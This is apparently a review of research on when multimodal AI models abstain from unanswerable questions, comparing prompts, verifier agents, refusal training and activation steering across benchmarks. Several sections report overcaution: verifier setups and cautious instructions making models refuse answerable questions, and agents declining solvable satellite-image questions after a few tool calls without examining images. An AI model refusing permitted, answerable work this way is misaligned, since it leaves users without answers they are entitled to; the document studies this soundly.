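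On the exam questions, Claude rated almost everything highly. Rejecting answers rated 3 or lower caught 26.5% of the unanswerable questions. Rejecting those rated 4 as well caught 58.9%, but it also rejected about a third of the answerable questions, and accuracy fell to 47.7%.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did little to raise recall on the documents. Under the ordinary prompt, recall went from 17.0% to 15.7% for Claude, from 2.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5 and from 3.6% to 4.8% for Qwen. *TRAPSBench* found mixed effects. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall by 4 to 13 points on each part of the test. But on false-premise questions about unpredictable scenes, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained 71.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary version. When invited to abstain, GPT-5 had a recall of 66% without reasoning and 57% with medium or high reasoning.

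A more specific instruction worked much better. Madhusudhan and colleagues had Claude first assess which evidence was present and which was missing, and then decide whether to answer. They compared this with three confidence measures, using the cut-off for ratings and for P(True), a model's estimate that its own answer is correct, that scored best on the test questions themselves:

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exam: correct | Exam: recall | Documents: correct | Documents: recall |
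|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence first | 64.3% | 62.8% | 46.4% | 82.8% |
| Confidence rating | 60.7% | 5.5% | 60.0% | 76.6% |
| Majority among ten replies | 49.0% | 17.3% | 41.4% | 69.2% |
| P(True) | 29.3% | 84.9% | 35.1% | 84.7% |

Assessing the evidence first gave the best result of any single-model method on the exam questions, and accuracy did not fall below the ordinary prompt's 60.7%. But on the documents, it lowered accuracy by 21 points. The remaining confidence baseline, the probability of Qwen's top answer, was useless because its best cut-off rejected every question.

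Madhusudhan and colleagues chose the cut-offs by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a single score for all outcomes:

MCC = (A × B − E × R) ÷ √[(A + E)(A + R)(B + E)(B + R)]

Here A is the number of correct answers, B the number of correct abstentions, E the number of wrong answers, including every answer to an unanswerable question, and R the number of refusals on answerable questions. A perfect model scores 1. The paper lists random abstention at 0, but this formula gives it about −0.2 on the exam questions because it also penalizes ordinary mistakes. The majority vote's exam score of −0.109 is therefore better than random. It implies that Claude refused about 12% of the answerable questions and 17% of the unanswerable ones, so disagreement among replies was a weak signal but not a misleading one, although Madhusudhan and colleagues take the score as proof that disagreement is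 unreliable.

### A second model as verifier

Two multi-agent designs separate answering from checking. A "reasoner" answers the question, and a "verifier", another copy of the same model, sees the question, the evidence and the proposed answer. In the sequential design, the verifier either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know". In the iterative design, it can also request revisions for up to three rounds.

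On the exam questions, a verifier raised Claude's recall to 82.9%, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. GPT-5 balanced the two better. With a verifier, the warning and step-by-step reasoning, it got 58.7% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 64.4% of the unanswerable ones.

The table shows how adding the sequential verifier changed results on the documents when the prompt already included the warning. The last column gives the Effective Reliability score of Whitehead and colleagues, with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. Both this score and the over-refusal rates are calculated from the published percentages.

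| Model | Verifier | Answerable: correct | Abstention recall | Over-refusal | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 64.6% | 71.2% | 9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 45.4% | 94.3% | 45% | 17.1 |
| GPT-5 | No | 61.2% | 53.5% | 7% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 57.3% | 74.5% | 21% | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | No | 59.8% | 37.9% | 7% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Yes | 42.7% | 74.6% | 36% | 0.2 |

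By this score, the verifier helps all three models, although Claude refuses almost half of the answerable questions with it. MCC gives the opposite ranking, with Claude's best result on the documents at 0.430 alone and 0.383 with a sequential verifier. Which setup is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. For Claude, the verifier is better when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the reward for a right one. For GPT-5, the threshold is about one seventh of the reward.

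The verifier's instructions explain some of the over-refusal. They state that "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining", and in the sequential design they also require the verifier to abstain when it thinks the reasoner has made a mistake, even if the question has an answer. Allowing revisions raised GPT-5's accuracy on the documents under the ordinary prompt from 55.8% to 60.1%, but lowered its recall from 69.4% to 48.9%. Claude's results hardly changed.

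### Absent, degraded and contradictory evidence

Madhusudhan and colleagues compared types of damage using Claude with the warning prompt and step-by-step reasoning:

| Part | Damage | Unanswerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Question rewritten so that the image can't answer it | 65 | 78.5% |
| Exam | Question made ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
| Exam | Image blurred, darkened or crossed by bars | 60 | 43.3% |
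| Exam | Large parts of the image masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents | Pages hidden, or figures masked or blurred | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers changed or erased, or columns merged | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | Question moved outside the period covered, or false rows added | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is clearly absent, but try to repair or reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. The document results mostly fit this conclusion. The exam results fit less well, because masking and cropping remove the most evidence yet led to the fewest abstentions. They suggest that a sensible question and a few remaining fragments of the image lead the model to infer the rest. But degraded evidence does not always have that effect. When they used Claude's confidence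 ratings on the documents, blurred figures were the easiest damage to detect, at 96.4%.

Some of the "failures" may be reasonable answers. In one example, the question asks for the colour of a layer in a diagram, and according to an added note, a later revision of the document shows it in grey. The original diagram is still there, so a careful reader could give the colour it shows. Similarly, when a number in a table has been replaced with another plausible one, a model reading the table has no way to detect the change.

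Faults in the question were also easier to detect in *TRAPSBench*. Without an invitation to abstain, GPT-5 Pro declined 0.4% of the questions about clips that stopped before an unpredictable outcome and 23.8% of those that contained a false premise about a complete clip. All 16 models abstained more often, on average, when the fault was in the question.

The format of the evidence can affect whether a model abstains as much as missing evidence does. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) removed the part of a spectrum that contained the decisive dip and presented the rest as a table or a plot. With low reasoning, the model Luna abstained on all 16 tables with wavelengths in nanometres, but on none of the 16 tables that used electronvolts and on at most 19% of the plots. Three other configurations never replied "undetermined" in any format.

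### An estimated human score

Without testing any humans, Madhusudhan and colleagues estimated an expert's MCC at 0.83, compared with 0.344 for Claude, their best system, averaged over the two parts. They estimated the expert's accuracy on the answerable exam questions at 78.9% by scaling published human and model scores, and assumed 90% for the documents. They also assumed that an expert would abstain on 98.5% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones.

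The last two assumptions account for much of the gap, and they are generous to the human experts. A real expert would sometimes decline a hard question, and might well answer the question about the diagram's colour. People would probably still do better than these models, but the size of their lead is unknown.

### Agents that give up too early

The models in MM-AQA date from 2025. By November 2026, some newer models had the opposite fault when they could always abstain. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models tools for analysing decades of satellite images and asked each model 238 questions about changes on the ground, three times each. The models could answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, and this was the correct answer to 12 of the 238 questions.

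| Model | Abstained when it should, out of 36 runs | Over-refusal: quantities computed from the data | Over-refusal: recognising what is on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 0.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 0.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 2.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 41.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

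GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra usually declined recognition questions after two or three tool calls, without looking at any images. Many of these questions were solvable. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of them in all three runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Gemini 3 Flash almost never abstained. It reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89% of its answers to answerable questions, and 15% of those confident answers were wrong.

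The other models' high recall is less impressive than it looks because the 12 questions cover periods with too few clear satellite images, which an agent can detect by counting images and checking cloud cover. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the models without the abstention option, so the results don't show whether the models would abstain unprompted.

### Whether training is needed more than prompting

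Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that good abstention requires training rather than better prompts or more agents. They trained no models, so their experiments can't show that training works better. Their results also show that a prompt can help a lot, since asking Claude to assess the evidence first raised its recall on the exam questions from 1.2% to 62.8% without lowering accuracy. The stronger argument for training is that people seldom tell a model that it may decline to answer. A developer could say so in a standing instruction, but the document results show that the same instruction can hurt performance much more on one task than on another, where it has almost no negative effect.

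A prompt also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that telling models to abstain when uncertain made them much more reliable on ordinary photographs. The instruction did not work for classifying galaxies by shape, where the models lacked the knowledge needed to identify their doubtful answers.

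Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, did test training, though on a small model. Zhang started with a Qwen2.5-VL-3B already trained to answer multiple-choice questions and added abstention in several ways, including further training on refusals and a veto. The veto uses a probe on the model's scores for the first token of its reply to replace doubtful answers with "none of the above". The test used 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions from MM-UPD, all of which listed that option.

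| Method | Abstention recall | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Refusal training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| Veto, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Veto, threshold set to limit losses to 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Veto, threshold set to avoid any loss | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |

Refusal training raised recall by 33 points, with a net loss of 107 correct answers, or 1.9% of the answerable questions. On a separate set of diagrams with 912 answerable questions, it lost four correct answers and gained five, and recall was about five points higher than with the veto at the 0.5% limit. Training can therefore improve abstention while losing few correct answers, at least when every question has a "none of the above" option. But the veto achieved more than half of the recall gain on MM-UPD, lost hardly any correct answers, and left the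 answering model unchanged.

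## Free-text refusals: what instructions and further training change

An LMM answering in free text has no "none of the above" option, so it must abstain in its own words, which researchers usually call a refusal. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, gave 12,158 unanswerable questions to 28 LMMs, which refused only 21.3% of them on average. Suresh and colleagues later used 900 of these questions to compare ways of raising the refusal rate in three small models. Adding an instruction raised it to as much as 80%, and further training to as much as 95%. Neither study tested the trained models on comparable questions that the images could answer, and other experiments from 2026 show that similar methods can make models refuse such questions too.

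### Four kinds of question

LMMs wrote the MoHoBench questions about 2,334 images, mostly everyday photographs from COCO. The examples below are about a picture of elephants near water. The refusal rates are averages across five Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL models on a sample of 1,000 questions.

| Category | Questions | Example | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | 3,122 | Why are the elephants gathering near the water now? | 30.4% |
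| False premise | 2,623 | How do the elephants keep warm in the blizzard? | 66.6% |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Does the scene evoke the interconnectedness of living beings? | 3.5% |
| Vague | 2,430 | What colour is the thing behind them? | 12.2% |

The average refusal rate of 21.3% probably understates how often models refuse such questions in general, because Zhu, Duan and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer. Those five included both the model that refused most often, Llama-3.2-90B (55.3%), and the one that refused least often, QVQ-72B (7.4%). Larger models refused somewhat more often, but the correlation was weak (0.46). Phi-3.5-Vision, with only 4.2 billion parameters, refused 30% of the questions. GPT-4o rated Llama-3.2-90B's explanations for its refusals the worst of any model's.

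The 3.5% average refusal rate for subjective questions conflicts with another published result. Subjective questions made up 31.2% of Llama-3.2-90B's refusals, which implies that the model refused about 53% of the subjective questions. Even if the other four models refused none, the five-model average would be above 10%.

### Whether a subjective question is unanswerable

Many subjective questions count as unanswerable under Madhusudhan and colleagues' test because several competing answers are equally defensible. Another photograph could answer a question about a hidden object, but whether a scene evokes interconnectedness depends on who is looking. A reply such as "Many people would feel that" doesn't invent anything about the image, and most people would probably find it more useful than a refusal.

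A low refusal rate on subjective questions is therefore weak evidence that a model invents things. These questions make up a third of MoHoBench, and leaving them out would raise the five models' average refusal rate from 28% to 36%. The scoring partly allows for this difference by also counting indirect refusals, such as calling the question complex and giving no definite answer.

The context-dependent questions raise a similar problem. When asked whether mostly locals or tourists visit a shop, one model noted the lack of English signs, said locals seemed more likely and answered "locals". Zhu, Duan and colleagues present this reply as dishonest. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, would accept such an inference if the model clearly presented it as plausible and unconfirmed.

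### Fewer refusals with noisy images

Zhu, Duan and colleagues also degraded the images for the 1,000 sampled questions. Two kinds of random noise lowered the refusal rates of all five models, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. When they reduced the contrast, which darkened the images, the effect ranged from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.2.

They suggest that a model can still pick out some patterns in a noisy image and so becomes overconfident. Noise could also hide the evidence that a premise is false. A model can reject the question about the blizzard only if it can see that there is no snow. Refusal rates by category would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports them only for the change in contrast.

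With lower contrast, refusals fell only for subjective questions, from 3.52% to 2.96%. Zhu, Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely more on language when answering such questions. The difference is about seven replies out of 1,250, too few to support that conclusion.

### Instructions before and after the question

Suresh and colleagues kept the images and questions the same and varied only the instructions, so any change in refusals came from the prompt. A language model, Qwen3.5, gave each reply one of four labels. For the beach photograph and the question "Why did the dog's owner come here today?", they would apply like this:

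| Label | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Attempted answer | "To play fetch with the dog." |
| Evidence-based refusal | "The photograph doesn't show why the owner came." |
| Safety-based refusal | "I can't help with tracking someone's movements." |
| Generic refusal | "I can't answer that." |

They tested three instructions. The evidence instruction was to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general instruction was "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why." The safety instruction was to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, so the safety instruction gave no reason to refuse. The table shows the share of questions refused for any reason.

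| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence, before the question | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence, after the question | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| General, before | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| General, after | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |
| Safety, before | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Safety, after | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |

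The evidence and general instructions increased refusals in every model, and most of the new refusals cited missing evidence or a faulty question. But for InternVL3-2B, the smallest model, the general instruction worked better than the evidence instruction, which explained what to look for. The general instruction also produced more evidence-based refusals, 37% compared with 32%. The safety instruction nearly doubled this model's refusals, although only 1.3% of its replies cited safety. InternVL3-2B may therefore have reacted partly to the mention of refusing, whatever reason the instruction gave.

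Much of the improvement also came from subjective questions. With the evidence instruction before the question, InternVL3-8B's refusal rate rose from 3% to 52% on subjective questions and from 63% to 89% on questions with false premises. Subjective questions account for 43% of the additional refusals for InternVL3-8B, 43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28% for InternVL3-2B.

Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusals by about eight points for both InternVL models and raised them by 15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Moving the general instruction produced the same pattern. The wording may complicate this comparison, because both instructions refer to "the following" question or request, which no longer makes sense when they come last. The models may differ in how they handle that mismatch as well as in how they respond to position.

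Individual replies also changed more than the totals suggest. The safety instruction, placed before the question, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by only 1.6 points, but 21.8% of its replies changed label. Slightly more replies changed from refusal to answer than from answer to refusal, and the rest of the changes were between kinds of refusal.

### Four ways to train a model to refuse

Both studies compared the same four training methods:

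- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good example replies.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of good and bad replies. It makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one, using the original model's probabilities as the baseline.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT with a term that raises the odds of the good reply relative to the bad one.
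- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also uses pairs, but compares the average probability per piece of text and needs no baseline model.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues used refusals by GPT-4o and o1 as the good replies and replies from the models they had tested as the bad ones. They mixed in an equal amount of general preference data to limit over-refusal. The table shows refusal rates without added instructions.

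| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhu, Duan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Suresh and colleagues | InternVL3-8B, Suresh and colleagues | InternVL3-2B, Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.7% | 26.6% | 13.9% |
| SFT | 98.9% | 94.9% | 90.3% | 87.7% |
| DPO | 83.0% | 88.7% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| ORPO | 97.5% | 94.2% | 87.3% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 99.6% | 38.9% | 27.7% | 20.0% |

SFT and ORPO raised refusals sharply in every case. SimPO's results varied so widely that the choice of method may predict little on its own. After SimPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 99.6% of the questions in one study and 38.9% in the other. The studies used different judges, but the model's scores before training were only six points apart, so the judges probably explain little of this gap. Differences in the data or settings seem more likely. DPO was also inconsistent. It barely changed InternVL3-8B's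 refusal rate, but Zhu, Duan and colleagues report a rise from 13.1% to 96.9% for InternVL2.5-8B, an earlier model in the same family.

Higher refusal rates often came with poorer explanations. In MoHoBench, GPT-4o rated the explanations from 1 to 10, with scores of 1 to 3 for refusals that gave none. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 7.0 to 3.1, while DPO lowered it only to 6.2. The averages cover different questions, because the trained model also refused questions it had previously answered, and some of those refusals may be harder to explain. Still, an average of 3.1 suggests that the model often refused without giving a reason.

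Suresh and colleagues found that trained models often refused and answered in the same reply. Without an instruction, InternVL3-2B did this in 27.9% of its replies after SFT and 33.2% after ORPO, compared with 1.8% before training. With the evidence instruction, it did this in 30.8% of its replies after SFT.

Many of these mixed replies count as refusals in the published rates. After SFT, with the evidence instruction, InternVL3-2B had a refusal rate of 99.7%. Only three of its 900 replies were labeled "attempted answer", but 277 contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer. At least 274 mixed replies must therefore have been counted as refusals, so the model refused without attempting an answer on at most 69% of the questions. Counting mixed replies as refusals conflicts with the study's rule that any reply that commits to an answer is an attempted answer.

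### Changing activations instead

Suresh and colleagues also made the models refuse more often without further training, by changing their activations. They took a model's average activations at the end of the prompt for questions it had refused, and subtracted the average for questions it had answered. During testing, they added a fixed multiple of this difference to the model's activations at one layer.

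The change raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. Adding a random direction, or one built from shuffled labels, did not reliably raise them. Without an instruction, the effect was far smaller than that of SFT, and it was smallest on subjective questions, at 1.6 to 2.6 points.

### A weak test for over-refusal

To check for over-refusal, Suresh and colleagues asked the trained models to explain what was in each of the 176 test images. None of the 12 trained models refused any of these requests. The models with altered activations also passed when given four differently worded requests per image.

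This is a weak test, because a request for a description doesn't resemble the questions in MoHoBench. A model that had learned to refuse every specific question about an image could still describe the image. Accuracy on the MMMU exam questions is better evidence. Training changed it by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. But most of these questions are multiple-choice, so the results are weaker evidence about open-ended questions. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching set of answerable questions.

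Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, did test a cautious instruction on ordinary questions, with 2,000 each from VQA v2, GQA and POPE. It asked the model to abstain when the image didn't contain enough information and to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. They call it a safety instruction, but it is close in meaning to the evidence instruction above. The table shows how abstention changed from a normal prompt to the cautious one:

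| Model | VQA v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

Some of these abstentions were plainly unnecessary. Qwen3-VL-8B normally gave a bus's location as "On the street", but replied "Not visible" when told to be cautious. The POPE figures are less reliable, because Gupta and Chakraborty detected abstentions by searching for phrases such as "not visible". When asked "Is there a car in the image?", the model normally answered "No", but answered "Not visible" when told to be cautious. The two replies mean much the same, but the second counts as an abstention.

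They argue that the models could identify the answers but did not give them. To test this, they suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to abstention while keeping the cautious instruction in place. On VQA v2, Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%, correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. Most of the additional answers were right, which supports their argument.

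The other two datasets support it less well. On both, wrong answers rose more than correct ones, by 13 points versus 10 on GQA and 30 versus 27 on POPE. The intervention may have caused some of these mistakes, but at least some of the model's refusals were probably justified.

Gupta and Chakraborty also found that blurring the image changed the score of the first piece of text in an abstention. This shows that the decision to abstain depended on the image. It doesn't show that the model had the right answer available, because they measured the score of the abstention, not of the withheld answer.

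### Questions with a distracting or unanswerable part

A question can contain a mistake and still have an answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMOOC*, tested 18 models on a benchmark of more than 41,000 questions, some unanswerable and some answerable despite a distraction. For the beach photograph, the answerable kinds would look like this:

| Kind | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
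| Misleading premise | "The child looks happy. What is the dog carrying?" | "A red ball. I can't see a child." |
| Partly answerable | "What colour is the dog, and what is its name?" | "Brown. The photograph doesn't show its name." |
| Mismatched scene | "In this busy kitchen, what is the dog carrying?" | "A red ball, but this is a beach." |

The scores below are averages over the categories for open-ended questions. For unanswerable questions, each score combines the refusal rate with a rating of the explanation. For answerable questions, it combines accuracy with a similar rating.

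| Model | Unanswerable | Answerable with a distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 52.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.3 | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.1 | 45.4 |

Gemma 4 26B scored highest on the unanswerable questions, but Qwen3.5-122B scored 10 points higher than Gemma on the answerable ones. The low scores for Claude Opus 4.6 may reflect a problem with the format or scoring. Claude scored 88 on yes/no questions with a misleading premise but only 22 on open-ended ones, where the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 63.

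When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse unanswerable questions, it scored higher on those questions but lower on answerable ones. Asking it to reason step by step gave a better balance. In three small models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the ratings of their explanations on unanswerable questions by 6.5 to 13.5 points and changed accuracy on answerable questions by −2 to +14 points. But their scores on MMStar, a general test, fell by about four to five points. Direct preference optimization (DPO) produced smaller gains and losses.

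Kim, Jang and Kim looked more closely at questions that are only partly unanswerable. They wrote three questions for each of 3,100 images. One contained only a fault, one combined the fault with something answerable, and one was fully answerable. The faults included false premises, details too blurred to read, unverifiable assumptions, tasks that a model can't perform and harmful requests. For example, when asked "In front of the four elephants, what large object lies on the ground?", the model had to correct the number of elephants and name the object.

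The table shows accuracy on the faulty questions with a normal prompt, and with guidance on when to correct a premise, express uncertainty or refuse:

| Model | Fault only, normal | Mixed, normal | Fault only, guided | Mixed, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59% | 34% | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 42% | 72% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 85% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29% | 11% | 47% | 16% |
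| InternVL3-2B | 25% | 10% | 32% | 8% |

Guidance helped the three larger models on both kinds of question, but did little for the small ones on mixed questions. Even with guidance, GPT-5, one of the larger models, correctly handled only 18% of the mixed questions with false premises, up from 14%. Some of these failures may be harmless, as when a model names the object and ignores a wrong count in the question. Others would leave the person asking with a false belief.

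Kim, Jang and Kim then trained the two small models with SFT, followed by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. A reply scored 1 if it handled the faulty part correctly, 0.7 if it did so but got the answerable part wrong, and 0 otherwise.

They also tried SFT without any fully answerable questions. The table compares accuracy on mixed questions and on fully answerable ones:

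| Training | InternVL3-2B: mixed | InternVL3-2B: answerable | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: mixed | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 77% | 11% | 73% |
| SFT without answerable questions | 89% | 38% | 90% | 53% |
| SFT with answerable questions | 88% | 60% | 86% | 64% |
| The same SFT, then GRPO | 90% | 70% | 87% | 71% |

When trained without answerable examples, InternVL3-2B lost half of its accuracy on fully answerable questions. Including the 100 fully answerable examples in the standard SFT set of 1,200 recovered more than half of that loss, and GRPO recovered more. GPT-5-mini scored the replies during GRPO and also graded the final test, which may favour the models trained with GRPO. However, it agreed with people on 95% of a checked sample.

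All three versions of InternVL3-2B scored between 88% and 90% on the mixed questions, so a test containing only faulty questions would not have shown the difference between them.

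## Models that can judge a question unanswerable but answer it anyway

LMMs often answer questions that they would call unanswerable if asked. He and Chen measured this gap with 300 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. When given only the image and the question, eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed models on 16.3%. When asked whether the same questions could be answered from the image, the open models answered no for 78.0% and the closed models for 94.9%. He and Chen conclude that LMMs encode answerability internally but fail to act on it. All 11 models show the gap, but the evidence for a general internal signal is weaker, because what a model learns from this dataset barely carries over to others.

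### Labels that the question or the image gives away

Judging whether a question can be answered from an image should require both the question and the image. If a classifier can predict whether a question is labeled answerable from only one of them, the dataset leaks its labels, and a model could learn to abstain without comparing the two. To test for leakage, He and Chen gave an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the image alone or the question alone, including its answer options if it had any. They recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt and trained a small neural network to predict the label from them.

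One of the datasets they tested, *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 2,354 questions about photographs, geometry diagrams, tables and screenshots of code. In one screenshot, a random number determines whether a program prints "Hello" or "World". Nobody can know whether it will print "Hello", but it will not print "hello", because the program always capitalizes the word.

| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy from question alone | Accuracy from image alone | Always guessing the larger class |
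|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 15,245 | 90.2% | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| TUBench: photographs | 500 | 77.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| TUBench: geometry | 974 | 77.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TUBench: tables | 400 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 50.0% |
| TUBench: code | 480 | 57.3% | 61.9% | 55.4% |
| UNK-VQA | 11,036 | 54.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| VAD-R | 300 | 48.2% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The 90% on MM-UPD comes from its answer options, which often show that the right answer is missing. The unanswerable tables in TUBench have blanked-out cells, so the classifier only had to detect a blank. UNK-VQA shows no leakage.

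The classifier also found no leakage in VAD-R, He and Chen's own dataset, but it had only 300 test questions to learn from. The same method found strong leakage in TUBench's 500 questions about photographs, so it would probably have caught leakage that strong in VAD-R, though it could have missed a weaker form.

### How He and Chen filtered the questions

VAD-R is short for Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales. He and Chen built it in three steps:

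1. Qwen3.5-122B wrote questions about photographs from DOCCI, a collection with detailed descriptions. The questions were about counts, attributes, positions and written text. After a first quality check, 30,386 remained.
2. A classifier that saw only the question tried to predict each label. He and Chen kept roughly the third that it found hardest, which left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them unanswerable.
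3. Qwen3.6-27B checked each unanswerable question against the photograph and the proposed explanation of what was missing. Only 926 passed. He and Chen added 926 answerable questions and split the total into 1,226 for training, 326 for development and 300 for testing.

More than three quarters of the unanswerable questions failed the third step. One likely reason is that a wrong label alone can make a question hard for the classifier. The third step did not cover answerable questions, but a person who checked 100 test questions, both answerable and unanswerable, found 93 correctly annotated.

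Only 9.5% of the unanswerable questions are about absent objects. In 52%, the relevant detail is too small or unclear, and in 44%, something hides it. Some questions have both problems. A typical example is "What is the number on the blue billboard?" when the billboard is far away.

### Direct answers and prompted judgements

In the direct test, the prompt was only the question. The judgement prompt was "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?", to be answered yes or no.

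| Model | Unanswerable: abstained when answering directly | Unanswerable: rejected when asked to judge | Answerable: rejected when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
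| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 81.5% | 25.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 4.6% | 91.4% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

When answering directly, the open models never abstained on answerable questions, and the closed models abstained on 2% of them. When asked to judge whether a question could be answered, the open models rejected 23% of the answerable questions and the closed models 32%. Part of the gap between the two tests therefore comes from the models being more willing to reject any question when asked to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones by 37 percentage points in the judgement test and 11 in the direct test. For GPT-5.4-mini, the differences were 80 and 12 points, so most of its gap comes from distinguishing the two kinds of question better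 when asked to judge.

A model might use the same evidence in both tests but need more of it to abstain unprompted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash allow a rough check, because they sometimes abstained on answerable questions in the direct test (3.3% and 2.6%). If the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for both kinds of question, their judgements predict that at those over-refusal rates Claude would abstain on about 54% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini on about 73%. They actually abstained on 14.6% and 22.5%. Each over-refusal rate is based on only four or five abstentions, but the shortfall is so large that a stricter threshold probably doesn't explain all of it.

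The way He and Chen selected questions also widens the gap between judging a question unanswerable and abstaining from it. Their third step kept questions that a model judged unanswerable when asked to check them, but no step selected questions on which models abstained without being asked to check. Qwen3.6-27B made that selection and then scored 96.7% on the resulting questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B judged answerability with 74.7% accuracy on these questions, but with only 52.4% accuracy on UNK-VQA, which people labelled.

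A direct answer doesn't always contradict the judgement that a question is unanswerable. Someone might estimate that a distant flock has 40 birds and still agree that nobody could count them reliably from the photograph. Their mistake would be presenting the estimate as a count.

Abstention also depended on the type of question. In the direct test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B abstained on 67% of the unanswerable questions about position and on none about counting. When asked to judge whether the questions could be answered, it labeled 100% of the position questions and 43% of the counting questions unanswerable. "I can't see one" is a natural reply to a question about where something is, whereas "how many" calls for a number.

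### Finding an answerability direction

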